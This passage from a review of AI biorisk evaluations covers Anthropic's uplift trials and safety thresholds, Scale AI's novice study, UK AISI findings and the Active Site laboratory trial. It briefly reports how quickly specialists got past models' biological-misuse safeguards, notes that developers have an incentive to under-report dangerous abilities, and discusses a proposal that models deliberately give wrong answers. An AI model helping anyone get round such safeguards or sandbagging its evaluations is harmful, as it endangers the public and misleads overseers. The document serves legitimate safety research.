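The groups were also too small to estimate the ratio precisely. Anthropic reports a margin of plus or minus 13 points for both the internet-only and Opus 4 averages, but doesn't define the margin in its description of the trial. If the margins are standard deviations and each group had nine people, the 95% confidence interval around 2.53 runs from roughly 1.7 to 3.7. If they are 95% intervals, the range is about 1.4 to 4.4. In both cases the trial is good evidence of some uplift on a written task, but it is too imprecise to show whether the true ratio is above or below 2.8.

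Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (September 2025) presented the trial as an important update to RAND's null result. Models had improved since 2023, but Anthropic had also removed the safeguards, and Deloitte's rubric gave credit for separate steps, whereas RAND's judges rated each plan's chance of working as a whole. A better model, fewer refusals and a more sensitive score could all have widened the gap between the results, and the two studies cannot show how much each contributed.

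### Why Anthropic applied AI Safety Level 3

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rulebook for severe risks, ties sets of safeguards called AI Safety Levels to capability thresholds. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), a model reaches the threshold for Level 3 (ASL-3) if it can "significantly assist individuals or groups with basic STEM backgrounds" in obtaining, producing or deploying chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A basic STEM background means, for example, an undergraduate degree in science or engineering, so the threshold mainly concerns people close to what this literature calls novices.

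Under Level 3, filters built from language models screen conversations as they happen and block a narrow range of material related to biological weapons. Anthropic also monitors for misuse and pays people who report ways to get past the filters. Level 3 also adds stricter security to protect the model's weights from theft by anyone other than a state.

Anthropic measures how much a model helps compared with the tools available in 2023. With a more recent baseline, successive models could each add a little more help without any of them crossing the threshold.

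The company distinguishes two uses of a test. A rule-out test aims to establish that a model is safely below a threshold, and a rule-in test aims to establish that it has crossed. Anthropic mostly ran rule-out tests, which are easier, and Opus 4's results on them were mixed:

- Deloitte staff questioned Opus 4 over three days and noted substantially increased risk in certain parts of the process, though the model still made critical errors that would have stopped many attackers.
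- On two long automated virology tasks, where Anthropic treated a score below 50 percent as ruling the threshold out and one above 80 percent as ruling it in, Opus 4 scored 83 percent and 72 percent.
- On 33 questions about biological weapons, it beat experts on 17. Anthropic's level of concern was 27, and Sonnet 3.7 had managed 18, although Anthropic considered the human grading unreliable.

Some outside testers also reported that Opus 4 performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tested before. The planning ratio of 2.53 is consistent with a model near the threshold, with some results above it and some below.

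Anthropic could not clearly rule out that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, so it applied Level 3 as a precaution, without concluding that the model had crossed it. Anthropic said it was still evaluating whether the protections were necessary and might return to Level 2 if they were not. It left Sonnet 4 at Level 2, although the trial had used an early version of Sonnet 4 that was probably less capable than the one it released.

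The planning trial was only one reason for the decision. After releasing Sonnet 3.7 under Level 2, Anthropic resolved to protect its next most advanced model more strongly, even without proof that this was necessary, because it wanted the safeguards ready in advance and expected to have to debug them. The company was already inclined towards caution by the time Deloitte had scored the Opus 4 plans, so the decision is poor evidence of how dangerous anyone there thought the model was.

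### Epoch AI's critique

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, published a careful outside examination of this reasoning the following month. Ho and Berg compared the biological tests of eight companies and objected that readers could not tell where Anthropic's thresholds of 2.8 and 5 came from, what the rubric contained, or even what range of scores was possible. Anthropic may have withheld the rubric to avoid helping attackers, but publishing the range of scores would not have helped them.

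The upper threshold is puzzling because it implies a score of 125 percent. Unless scores could go above 100, the trial could not have confirmed the danger. The lower threshold is odd too. A ratio of 2.8 corresponds to an average score of 70 percent, so under the published rule a model could have brought its users within 30 points of a perfect plan and still counted as acceptable.

Anthropic probably took the thresholds from its analysis of real threats. It says it adopted similar ones, while admitting that written trials are much weaker proxies for real attacks. Few people would succeed in a real attack without AI, so a fivefold rise is possible there. A threshold for the absolute score or the number of critical failures would have avoided the problem, and Anthropic later used counts of critical failures in its trials with experts.

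Ho and Berg also point out that companies have an incentive to under-report dangerous abilities, or to test for them less thoroughly, since a worrying result brings delay and expense. They would therefore place more trust in tests by outside bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute or RAND. The warning is sound in general, but it does not explain Opus 4, because Anthropic chose the more expensive outcome when it could have ignored the result under its published threshold.

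Ho and Berg's comparison favours Anthropic over its rivals. They counted ten biological evaluations for Opus 4 and four for OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, and found that none of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had given clear risk thresholds for individual tests. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), which compared seven developers in July 2025, credits only Anthropic with a human uplift trial. Ho and Berg judged o4-mini broadly as capable as Opus 4, but nobody had put it through the same trial, so a competing model may have given as much uplift at the time without anyone measuring it.

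They also doubted that written tests could answer people who are sceptical of the whole danger. Sceptics argue that an attacker needs physical skill and a well-equipped laboratory, which is expensive and hard to assemble unnoticed. A planning trial barely tests either obstacle. Others reply that many people already have access to laboratories.

In 2024 Anthropic ran a pilot study in which eight people carried out basic laboratory procedures, some using a version of Claude and others only the internet. Anthropic saw no uplift, but both groups did surprisingly well, which the company took as a hint that tacit knowledge might be less of a barrier than many believe. A study with easy tasks cannot show much uplift, because people who already succeed have no room to improve, and success at basic procedures is weak evidence of success at hard ones. Anthropic called the evidence weak and went on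 to co-sponsor a larger laboratory study.

Ho and Berg concluded that the tests were not strong evidence that language models could enable amateurs to build biological weapons, but that Anthropic was still largely justified in applying Level 3. These conclusions are compatible because filters and better security cost little compared with a pandemic, so a plausible risk is enough to justify the safeguards. A company or government would need much stronger evidence to justify a decision to stop training models.

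### Trials with experts

Anthropic then tested people who already knew biology. A higher level of its policy, ASL-4, concerned help for state programmes with moderate resources. The system card for Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025, describes a planning study in which biologists with doctoral-level training wrote a step-by-step laboratory protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus. Deloitte designed the task and a rubric with 18 possible critical failures, any one of which would probably make the protocol useless.

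Participants with Opus 4.5 scored 0.668 out of 1 on average, which Anthropic reports as 1.97 times the internet-only group's score. The company had registered in advance that a ratio above 2, or an average of fewer than 4.5 critical failures, would be an important signal of growing capability. Opus 4.5 met neither criterion, though it came close on the ratio. Participants using it averaged 5.8 critical failures.

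A ratio of 1.97 implies that the internet-only group averaged about 0.34. Ten people used Opus 4.5, so if one of them had scored about 0.1 higher, the ratio would have reached 2. With groups this small, a ratio just below 2 is not meaningfully different from one just above it.

Participants had four days in the Opus 4.5 trial but two in the Opus 4 trial, so the raw scores are not directly comparable. Anthropic divided each score by that of the matching internet-only group, which helps correct for the difference because that group also did better with more time. The resulting ratio was 1.32 for Sonnet 3.7 and 1.82 for Opus 4, and most of the rise up to Opus 4.5 came between those two models. Between Opus 4 and Opus 4.5, the raw score rose a good deal more than the ratio, from 0.498 to 0.668, partly because of the extra days.

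In 2026 Anthropic ran the virus protocol study again for Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model. Of the 28 experts, six had only the internet, ten had Claude Opus 4.6, and twelve had a version of Mythos Preview without safeguards. Anthropic also had Mythos Preview attempt the task by itself five times with extra software tools.

| Model | Average critical failures, out of 18 | Score divided by internet-only score |
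|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 9.57 | 1.32 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 8.36 | 1.82 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.8 | 1.97 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6.6 | not stated |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 4.3 | not stated |

Anthropic describes the protocols written with Mythos Preview as significantly better than those of the internet-only group. Secondary accounts give average scores of 0.64 with the model and 0.37 without it, a ratio of about 1.7. Anthropic states neither number in its written results. A reader's summary of the same chart, *Section 2*, puts the internet-only group at 0.27, which would make the ratio about 2.4. The counts of critical failures are more reliable, though Anthropic gave 5.8 failures for Opus 4.5 in that model's card and 5.6 in the Mythos Preview card.

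Progress was also uneven, since people using Opus 4.6 made more critical failures than people using the older Opus 4.5. With ten people in each group, chance could easily explain the difference. The Opus 4.6 group also had only three days to fit in its 16 hours of work, while the Opus 4.5 group had four.

No participant wrote a complete protocol. The best one with Mythos Preview had two critical failures, the same as the best with Opus 4.6. Working alone, Mythos Preview averaged 4.0 critical failures, slightly fewer than the experts who used it averaged, so the experts may have added little. Anthropic notes that there would still be a large gap between writing a perfect protocol and carrying it out, because the laboratory work is difficult even for experts.

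Anthropic changed its standard between the two system cards. For Opus 4.5, fewer than 4.5 critical failures would have been an important signal, while for Mythos Preview the company looked for fewer than 1.8. The Mythos Preview group averaged 4.3, which would have met the old standard but fell well short of the new one. Anthropic also stopped using the study as evidence about ASL-4 and used it instead as evidence about known weapons.

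There are reasonable arguments for both changes. The virus already has a published protocol, so the task does not test whether a model can help create something new, and one critical failure is enough to ruin the work. Anthropic had also called its old standard highly conservative and said it might revise that standard. Even so, a company that registers a standard in advance should point out when a later model meets it.

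A second Mythos Preview study asked ten experts to spend up to 16 hours writing a detailed plan for a catastrophic biological agent. Outside graders found no plan that the model had both greatly improved and made likely to succeed, and even the best had technical gaps. Anthropic calls this an uplift trial but describes no internet-only group, so the graders could only estimate how much the model had helped. They noticed that the model sometimes elaborated on a participant's unworkable idea without questioning it. Specialists in the relevant fields, however, consistently produced largely feasible scenarios, which supports Anthropic's description of the model as a multiplier of expertise that people already have.

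### Known weapons and novel weapons

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 and withdrew its pledge to pause development when safeguards fell short. The new policy has two biological and chemical thresholds. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to make or obtain, and then use, known weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. CB-1 closely resembles the old Level 3 threshold. CB-2 concerns people with much greater means, such as a moderately resourced team backed by experts, and novel weapons whose damage could go "far beyond those of past catastrophes such as COVID-19".

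For Mythos Preview, Anthropic said it was hard to be confident whether a model had passed CB-1, but it applied filters and access controls as though this one had. It relied partly on a red-team exercise in which more than a dozen specialists rated the model's help from 0 to 4. The median rating was 2, meaning help that saves an expert meaningful time, and Anthropic regarded a median at that level as a sign of CB-1. Evidence for CB-2 required at least a third of the specialists to give a 4, the rating for rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert. None did, and only two biology specialists gave a 3.

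Several specialists independently observed that the model helped most where the user knew least. One cautioned that this may be an illusion, since people find it harder to spot mistakes outside their own field. If so, some of the help experts reported in neighbouring subjects was wrong advice they did not recognise.

Anthropic found one result that came closer to the higher threshold. In a test by Dyno Therapeutics, a company that uses AI to engineer gene therapies, Mythos Preview analysed a small set of measurements and designed new biological sequences. It beat the average of three-quarters of the 57 human participants, who came from the top of the American job market, but it did not beat the best of them. Anthropic considers this ability necessary but not sufficient for designing a new weapon.

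The company concluded that Mythos Preview had not crossed CB-2 because it was weak at open-ended scientific reasoning and at telling good ideas from bad ones. The conclusion depends on the meaning of "significantly help". Anthropic admitted that, on a very literal reading, Mythos Preview and many other models already significantly help such teams by making them more productive. It reads the phrase more narrowly, as something like constant access to a world-leading expert, and said it would probably rewrite the policy to match. The narrower reading makes sense, since otherwise a good search engine might meet the threshold, but Anthropic explained it only when it had a model for which the difference mattered.

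Anthropic treated Mythos 5, released in June 2026, as having CB-1 capabilities. It judged that the model did not cross CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for previous models. It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly uplift well-resourced attackers. This is close to the wording of CB-2, which also requires that the help extend to new weapons that could do far more damage than past catastrophes.

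Anthropic assessed other models in 2026 largely by comparison. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 concludes that the model did not advance beyond the company's most capable one, and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reaches a similar conclusion relative to Claude Fable 5, its most capable generally available model. In *Claude Opus 5*, a commentary on the latter card, Zvi Mowshowitz accepted the reasoning that if a similarly capable Mythos model had not crossed the thresholds, neither had Opus 5, but he noted that Opus 5 was marginally better than Mythos 5 at virology. Comparison saves time, but if Anthropic's uncertain judgement about Mythos 5 is wrong, the mistake also affects its judgement of every model it clears by reference to Mythos 5.

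Mythos 5.1 followed, with access limited to a small set of vetted organisations. Anthropic again decided that the model had not crossed CB-2. In *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, outside reviewers agreed that a crossing was unlikely, although they had only the public evidence. They objected that Anthropic's decision depended on subjective ratings from perhaps fewer than ten experts, with only three for chemical weapons. They also suspected that Anthropic had underestimated the model on the sequence-design test, because they estimated that the human participants had two to ten times as many resources as the model.

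### Developer and judge

Anthropic chooses the tests, sets the thresholds, interprets the results and sells the model. For Opus 4, one internal team wrote the capability report and another criticised it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the company's scaling policy, then made the decision. Deloitte scored the plans, SecureBio helped write some of the automated tests, and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation spent a week testing Opus 4.5. But Anthropic hired the graders, and none of these outside bodies decided whether the model had crossed a threshold.

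Anthropic applied the Level 3 safeguards before it had to, and it published enough figures for critics to question the fivefold threshold and for anyone to notice the change in the standard for critical failures. This record does not suggest that the company simply hides bad news. Publishing the figures made it easier to criticise and more trustworthy than if it had published only its conclusions.

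The weakness is greater now that Anthropic relies more on judgement, having acknowledged that Mythos Preview had saturated many of its most objective tests. The rewritten policy also lets the company say less about whether a model has crossed a threshold once it believes its safeguards are sufficient. That saves effort, but it removes a reason to make precise measurements of uplift when the public might most want them. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, thought Anthropic was right to release that model under Level 3 but that its process was breaking down.

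Anthropic gave outside testers a near-final version of Mythos 5.1 to examine for other dangers, such as the risks of autonomous AI, but disclosed no equivalent for chemical and biological risk. As a partial remedy, the model's reviewers wanted an independent body to see the private data behind the CB-2 decision, question the company and publish its own conclusion. The review reports that SecureBio had already done this for one of Anthropic's periodic risk reports. The reviewers thought major releases should get the same kind of review, though a reviewer would have to work quickly. Mythos 5.1 already has a successor, Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

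## Novices with chatbots on written biology tests, 2025–2026

Anthropic's planning trial tested only its own models, and nobody outside the company could repeat it on a competitor's. By 2025 the Virology Capabilities Test had become a common way to compare companies' models with human specialists. In February 2026 Scale AI, which supplies training data and tests for AI models, published a study with SecureBio in which novices answered questions from this test and seven others, with and without chatbots.

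### What the Virology Capabilities Test asks

Each of the 322 questions describes a practical problem in a virology laboratory, sometimes with an image, and lists statements about it. According to Zhang and colleagues, questions in this format list four to ten statements, and a person or model must pick every correct one and no others to get the question right.

This scoring helps explain why specialists do so badly. A virologist who judges each statement correctly 75 percent of the time would get all five statements in a question right about 24 percent of the time (0.75⁵), close to the 22.1 percent that virologists averaged. Someone who judged each statement correctly 90 percent of the time would score about 59 percent. A model can therefore more than double the experts' score with a much smaller advantage on each statement.

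The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use anything except language models and colleagues. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* (2026) reports that three dozen experts took the test, each answering only part of it. OpenAI's o3 beat 94 percent of them in 2025, or all but about two people.

Scores have risen since then. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives a score of about 61 percent for the OpenAI model released in November 2026, roughly three points more than GPT-6 Astra. The model scored the same on a revised version of the test that makes it harder to guess answers by shortcuts. SecureBio left out questions the model refused, so the score measures what the model knows, and an ordinary user would get less. The Hindustan Times article gave a range of 55 to 61 percent for the leading models in May, so the top score barely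 moved in half a year. GPT-6.2 Astra also did worse than earlier models on two other biology tests, and SecureBio saw no sudden jump in its biological abilities.

AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* warned in 2025 that models scoring as o3 did could turn amateurs into capable threat actors. But o3 took the test alone, so its score does not measure uplift.

### How the novice study worked

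Zhang and colleagues recruited 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Ten of them, mostly from subjects such as English, film and psychology, worked through six question-and-answer tests over two months. The other 47, who had a background in science or engineering and could program in Python, did the longer design and coding tasks, typically one each.

| Test | What it covers | Time limit per task | Tasks |
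|---|---|---|---|
| Long-Form Virology | A design problem in linked stages | 13 hours | 1 |
| Agentic Bio-Capabilities Benchmark | Coding, such as running simulated laboratory equipment | 5 hours | 3 |
| World Class Biology | Specialised research questions | 6 hours | 20 |
| Virology Capabilities Test | Troubleshooting in virology | 1.5 hours | 60 |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Practical work with human pathogens | 1.5 hours | 40 |
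| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Basic laboratory techniques | 1.5 hours | 40 |
| LAB-Bench | Reading papers, figures and DNA sequences | 1.5 hours | 28 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Questions at the limits of expert knowledge | 4 hours | 18 |

People in the model group could use several models at once and compare their answers, as a real attacker might. The models included o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from halfway through, Claude Opus 4. The internet-only group used ordinary web search. Every half hour, participants in both groups wrote down their best answer so far and how confident they were in it.

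The 47 programmers were randomly assigned to work with or without models. The other ten participants switched between the two conditions from one task to the next, so each person was compared with themselves. This removes differences in ability between the groups, but most of the tests then depend on ten people. Zhang and colleagues criticised earlier uplift studies for having only 8 to 10 participants. Their own ten answered far more questions each, which makes the result more reliable for those ten but doesn't show how other novices would do.

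### The size of the gain

The odds of a right answer were 4.16 times as high for novices with models as for novices without them (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). This is an odds ratio, not the risk ratio used elsewhere in this literature. The odds are the chance of getting an answer right divided by the chance of getting it wrong. Novices with only the internet were right about 5 percent of the time, which gives odds of 0.053. Multiplying by 4.16 gives 0.22, or a success rate of about 18 percent, in line with the "over 17%" that Zhang and colleagues report. Novices with models were therefore about three and a half times as accurate. From the same 5 percent baseline, the ends of the interval correspond to success rates of about 12 and 27 percent.

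Scores rose from 5.1 to 27.7 percent on the virology test and from 10.4 to 41.3 percent on the human pathogen test. The largest gain was on a coding task, from 16.7 to 77.8 percent, although nobody in either group scored above zero on another task from the same set. The model group's scores tended to improve as people kept working, while the internet-only group's hardly changed.

Pay may have widened the gap. Most participants in the written tests were staff paid by the hour, with no bonus for right answers. Zhang and colleagues point out that this gave them little reason to cheat, but it also gave them little reason to persist with a frustrating search. They could stop after half an hour without real progress. A determined person with only the internet might keep going for weeks, so the study probably understates what such a person could find.

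Long-Form Virology was the one test on which models did not help. The internet-only group scored 58.2 percent and the model group 53.4 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Both groups received the key scientific paper at the start. Zhang and colleagues think this meant participants had to read the right source but not find it, which would suggest that much of the uplift on the other tests came from finding and digesting information. Models also sometimes refused to help with this task, which is another possible cause. When the researchers ran four models on it without a human user, two refused most or all of the requests. The researchers also accidentally left out part of the instructions in the version they gave to people. The result is therefore only weak evidence against uplift on short questions carrying over to a long project.

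### Beating the experts

Experts had taken four of the eight tests, and novices with models outscored them on three. The novices scored 27.7 percent to the experts' 22.2 on the virology test, and 41.3 to 31.0 on the human pathogen test. The experts scored higher on basic molecular biology techniques, with 32.5 percent to the novices' 25.3.

The comparison favours the novices, who had up to 90 minutes for a question that experts had to answer within 30 minutes and without models. The scores show that a novice with a chatbot and more time can now match an expert on some written problems, which would have been very surprising in 2023. They do not show that the novice could do the expert's job, or that experts with models would not outscore the novices.

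### Models that did better alone

Novices using the models often scored lower than the models did alone. On the molecular biology test, the models alone scored 49.2 percent, almost twice the novices' score. On LAB-Bench, the models alone scored 60.5 percent and the novices scored 42.2 percent.

Part of the explanation is that the novices did not trust the models enough. About 83 percent tried to check what the models told them, and about half were unsure which model to believe when answers differed. Zhang and colleagues found that people who deferred more to the models tended to do better. A novice who accepted the best model's answer would have beaten one who tried to improve it, though novices could not know in advance which model was best. Copying an answer requires little skill, so uplift on written tests could grow even if models stopped improving.

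Novices did not always lower the models' scores. On Humanity's Last Exam, novices with models scored 27.8 percent, compared with 21.1 for the best model alone. On the human pathogen test, they matched the average model. Deferring to a model is also a good strategy only when the model is usually right. Participants were badly overconfident. When those with models said they were 100 percent sure of an answer, they were right about 45 percent of the time, compared with about 35 percent for the internet-only group. Confident mistakes matter more in a laboratory than on a test, because they can waste weeks of work.

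### What the 89.6 percent figure means

Zhang and colleagues report that 89.6 percent of participants with models had little difficulty getting information that could be misused, despite the models' safeguards. They infer that current safety techniques hardly reduce dangerous use.

The evidence for the 89.6 percent figure is thin. After each task, participants wrote a paragraph or more about how it had gone, and a language model searched these comments for complaints about refusals or filters. It found them from 10.4 percent of participants, and the other 89.6 percent did not mention the subject. The suggested questions asked what had been unhelpful or frustrating but did not ask about refusals. The percentages in this part of the analysis also fit a total of 77, but the study had only 57 people, so the analysis seems to count some people more than once.

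The participants were also answering test questions, most of which read like ordinary biology, while an attacker would have to ask for more openly dangerous things. Since participants could choose among several models, the figure mostly reflects the most permissive ones. In SecureBio's testing, Claude Opus 4 refused a large share of the questions on two of the tests the novices took, but only 11 percent of participants used that model. However, a real attacker can also switch to whichever model will answer, so one company's strict filters are less useful if a rival's equally capable model has none.

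Safeguards have also changed since the study. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) compares two models released six months apart. The institute's specialists needed 10 minutes to find a way past the first model's protections against biological misuse and more than seven hours for the second's. But the institute has found a way past the protections of every system it has tested. In late 2026, SecureBio tested an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra with its outer filters switched off, and it refused only about 2 percent of requests on one high-risk task. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a version that refused them all, and versions with the full safeguards refused throughout.

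Zhang and colleagues suggest that models should sometimes give plausible but wrong answers, because a determined user who gets a refusal knows to look elsewhere. Scale Labs, Scale AI's research division, repeats the suggestion in its summary. This safeguard would burden legitimate research, because vaccine researchers ask many of the same questions and would have to wonder whether any answer was deliberately false.

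### The UK AI Security Institute's results

The UK government's AI Security Institute, formerly the AI Safety Institute, gave people without a scientific background a task closer to laboratory work, which was to write a protocol, or step-by-step instructions, for recovering a virus. The odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times as high for people with AI models as for people with only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9).

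This too is an odds ratio, and the institute reports it without the two success rates. If 5 percent of the internet-only group wrote a feasible protocol, the model group's rate would be about 20 percent, or four times as high. If 40 percent did, the model group's rate would be about 76 percent, less than twice as high. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* (2025) reported the ratio as "almost five times more likely". That is roughly right only if feasible protocols were rare without a model.

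The same article says that the institute tested this ability in a real laboratory, which is an overstatement. The institute scored AI-generated protocols from 1 to 10, where a score below 5 means that the protocol lacks at least one essential part. It then tested some of the protocols in the laboratory to see whether the scores were sound. This improves on the planning studies by RAND, OpenAI and Anthropic, whose judges only read the plans, but it does not test the novices' own laboratory skill.

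The institute also found that models first wrote feasible protocols in late 2024, and that every leading model it tests now beats human experts at troubleshooting. Experts scored 44 percent on its biology troubleshooting questions, and the best models scored almost 90 percent higher, or in the low eighties. Other language models grade these answers, and the institute says it is still working out how to check the graders. Models remained poor at some tasks that involve no physical work, such as designing a piece of DNA from start to finish.

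The institute mentions laboratory work only briefly. In its internal studies, novices with a model could succeed at hard laboratory tasks, and those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. The institute gives no success rates and no results for people without a model. The link between use and success is also hard to interpret, because the keenest participants probably asked more questions and worked harder.

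### What a written score predicts about physical work

SecureBio called the Virology Capabilities Test a benchmark of tacit knowledge when it announced its public dashboard of test scores. The test measures the weak form of tacit knowledge, but not physical skill or teamwork.

A written test also does part of the novice's work in advance, because the expert who wrote the question has already noticed that something is wrong and decided which details matter. At the bench, a novice has to notice the problem and describe it to the chatbot, perhaps without knowing the right words. But laboratory work gives feedback that a written test does not, since a failed experiment shows that something was wrong, and a novice with enough time and materials can ask again.

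AI models can outscore people on one written test and trail them on another of apparently similar skills. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports results from two such tests. On 350 virology troubleshooting questions from SecureBio, all the models OpenAI tested beat the average human score of 40 percent. On 108 questions that required fixing a mistake in a published laboratory procedure, every model scored below 42 percent, the median for 19 scientists with doctorates. The second test required written answers instead of choices from a list. If a model's rank against experts depends this much on the test, neither score is a safe guide to results in the laboratory.

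Zhang and colleagues nevertheless write that models may be lowering the barrier of tacit technical knowledge. Their results support this for knowledge that people can put into words. They call the question of physical laboratory work urgent and open. They kept the study digital partly to limit the harm it could do.

Researchers are trying to connect the two kinds of evidence. *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, by Bryce Cai of SecureBio, describes checks of AI-generated protocols in real laboratories. *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (2026), by Stephen Turner, a data scientist at the University of Virginia, examines how far the tests are from estimating real danger. Turner and his colleagues have since received $3.4 million from the Hewlett Foundation to study how closely test scores track laboratory ability (UVA School of Data Science, *Hewlett Foundation Awards $3.4M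 to Study AI and Biosecurity Risks*, 2026).

The most direct evidence so far comes from a 2025 trial by Hong and colleagues, in which 153 novices worked in a laboratory with models of roughly the same generation as those in the Scale AI study.

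## The Active Site laboratory trial, 2025

Before this trial, published studies of novices doing real laboratory work either had at most ten participants or covered only short tasks. One was a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre. It was far too small to measure uplift, but its organisers learned a good deal from watching people work.

### The Los Alamos pilot

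*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* describes how ten employees with no laboratory experience tried, over three days, to make bacteria produce a harmless protein. Five had the internet and ChatGPT with OpenAI's o1 model, and five had only the internet. Everyone received the same materials and could make two attempts.

Three of the five people with ChatGPT finished on their first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. After the second attempts, four people with ChatGPT and three without it had finished. If ChatGPT made no difference, its group would still have led by at least that much about one time in four on the first attempt, and about half the time on the final totals. A chemical test, the strictest measure, then found the protein in three of the ChatGPT group's samples and two of the other group's.

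Laboratory staff also stepped in when participants got stuck, for example by helping them write a better question for ChatGPT. This helped more people finish, so the pilot cannot show how an unaided novice would do.

In an early rehearsal, a version of ChatGPT that could take in video and sound repeatedly gave volunteers instructions to press a red button on machines that had none. Switching to o1 seemed to solve the problem, although people then complained that its long answers slowed them down. *Press the Red Button, Dave* (2026), a commentary from the University of Virginia, points out that a confident mistake of this kind can waste hours in a laboratory and tempt people to improvise unsafely.

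The Los Alamos researchers recommended choosing a task that almost nobody can finish without AI. Active Site's main measure used such a task, but very few participants finished it with AI either.

### How the trial worked

Active Site, formerly Panoplia Laboratories, is a non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts. From late June to late August 2025, it ran a controlled trial with 153 novices. It randomly assigned 77 of them to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use only the internet. Participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions, or 156 hours, over eight weeks. Hong and colleagues published the results in February 2026.

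None of the participants had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main laboratory methods. About four in five were undergraduates, and half were studying a biological science. They averaged about 115 on a test of non-verbal reasoning, compared with 100 for the general population. Because they were mostly bright students, the results may not hold for the general public.

The trial had five tasks:

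- handling small volumes of liquid accurately, as a warm-up
- growing human cells (cell culture)
- assembling pieces of DNA (molecular cloning)
- producing a harmless virus that cannot reproduce by itself
- measuring a quantity of RNA

The core tasks were cell culture, cloning and virus production, which together represented the work of building a virus from its genetic code. Participants had a goal for each task but no instructions. They had to find a procedure, work out how to use the equipment and choose the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as many times as they liked.

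The model group could use any of the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3. The models ran without the safety classifiers that block dangerous exchanges, so the classifiers cannot explain a poor result. Everyone took a four-hour course in using language models before learning which group they were in. Four people in the internet-only group later admitted occasionally using AI tools, but leaving them out did not change the conclusions.

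Two coordinators collected and shuffled the participants' samples, so the staff who scored them did not know which came from participants who had access to models. Hong and colleagues registered the trial's design before it started and its full statistical plan before anyone analysing the data knew who was in which group. They also lowered the standard for virus production fivefold, because even their own staff could not meet the original one with the materials supplied. They made this change before the analysts knew who was in which group, so they could not have chosen the new standard to favour either group.

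Sentinel Bio, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation and the Frontier Model Forum funded the trial. The Forum is an industry body whose members include the companies that made the models, and staff from those companies also gave advice. The funders had no authority over the design, and blind scoring is a reasonable protection against any remaining bias.

### The main result

Four of the 77 people with models completed the core sequence (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6 percent). The risk ratio was 0.79 (95 percent confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62). The data are consistent with models cutting the success rate by three-quarters or raising it to about 17 percent. If two more people in the model group had finished, the ratio would have been about 1.2.

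| Measure | With models | Internet only | Risk ratio (95% interval) | When chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core sequence | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) | Planned, main outcome |
| Liquid handling | 82% | 78% | 1.05 (0.89–1.25) | Warm-up task |
| Cell culture | 69% | 55% | 1.25 (0.97–1.62) | Planned |
| Molecular cloning | 16% | 18% | 0.85 (0.42–1.69) | Planned |
| Virus production | 18% | 12% | 1.54 (0.72–3.29) | Planned |
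| RNA measurement | 10% | 7% | 1.58 (0.57–4.43) | Planned |
| A typical task, from pooled data | – | – | 1.42 (0.74–2.62) | Added afterwards |

The same few people tended to succeed at every task. Five people in the internet-only group completed all three core tasks, compared with about one expected if success at each task had been unrelated to success at the others. The main outcome therefore depends on a handful of able novices, who may also have needed a model least. In cell culture, an extra 15 points on the reasoning test was associated with nearly double the odds of success, while earlier biology experience made no visible difference.

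### Cell culture

Models came closest to a clear benefit in cell culture, where 53 of 77 people succeeded with them and 42 of 76 without. The p-value was 0.059, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 80 percent succeeded with models and 63 percent without, with a p-value of 0.025.

Hong and colleagues planned both comparisons, but the second is weaker evidence than it looks. They used a one-sided test, which counts only evidence that models help. A two-sided test would give p-values of about 0.1 and 0.05. Unlike OpenAI in its GPT-4 trial, they also didn't adjust for multiple comparisons, reasoning that each task involves a different skill. With four independent tests and no real effects, the chance of at least one false positive is about 19 percent.

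The timing data point the same way as the success rates. Half the model group had finished cell culture by day 31, compared with day 45 for the internet-only group. Averaged over the whole trial, the model group was about six days ahead. People with models also needed fewer attempts, typically three rather than four. The speed measures were planned, but only as exploratory analyses. A real but modest benefit is the most likely explanation for these results, although it is far from certain for any single task.

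### The pooled estimate and the intermediate steps

Because so few people finished the harder tasks, Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five tasks after the trial. They used a Bayesian model, which starts with a rough expectation of an effect's size and revises it using the data. The model also allowed for some participants being better at laboratory work than others.

It estimated that on a typical task of this kind, people with language models would succeed 1.42 times as often as people without them. If the model's assumptions hold, there is a 95% probability that the true ratio is between 0.74 and 2.62 (the 95% credible interval), and about an 85% probability that it is above 1. The upper end matches that of the main outcome only by coincidence. For the core sequence as a whole, the estimate was 1.32, with a range from 0.69 to 2.35. Active Site's public summary gives this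 range, rounded, as its best estimate of uplift for the average novice.

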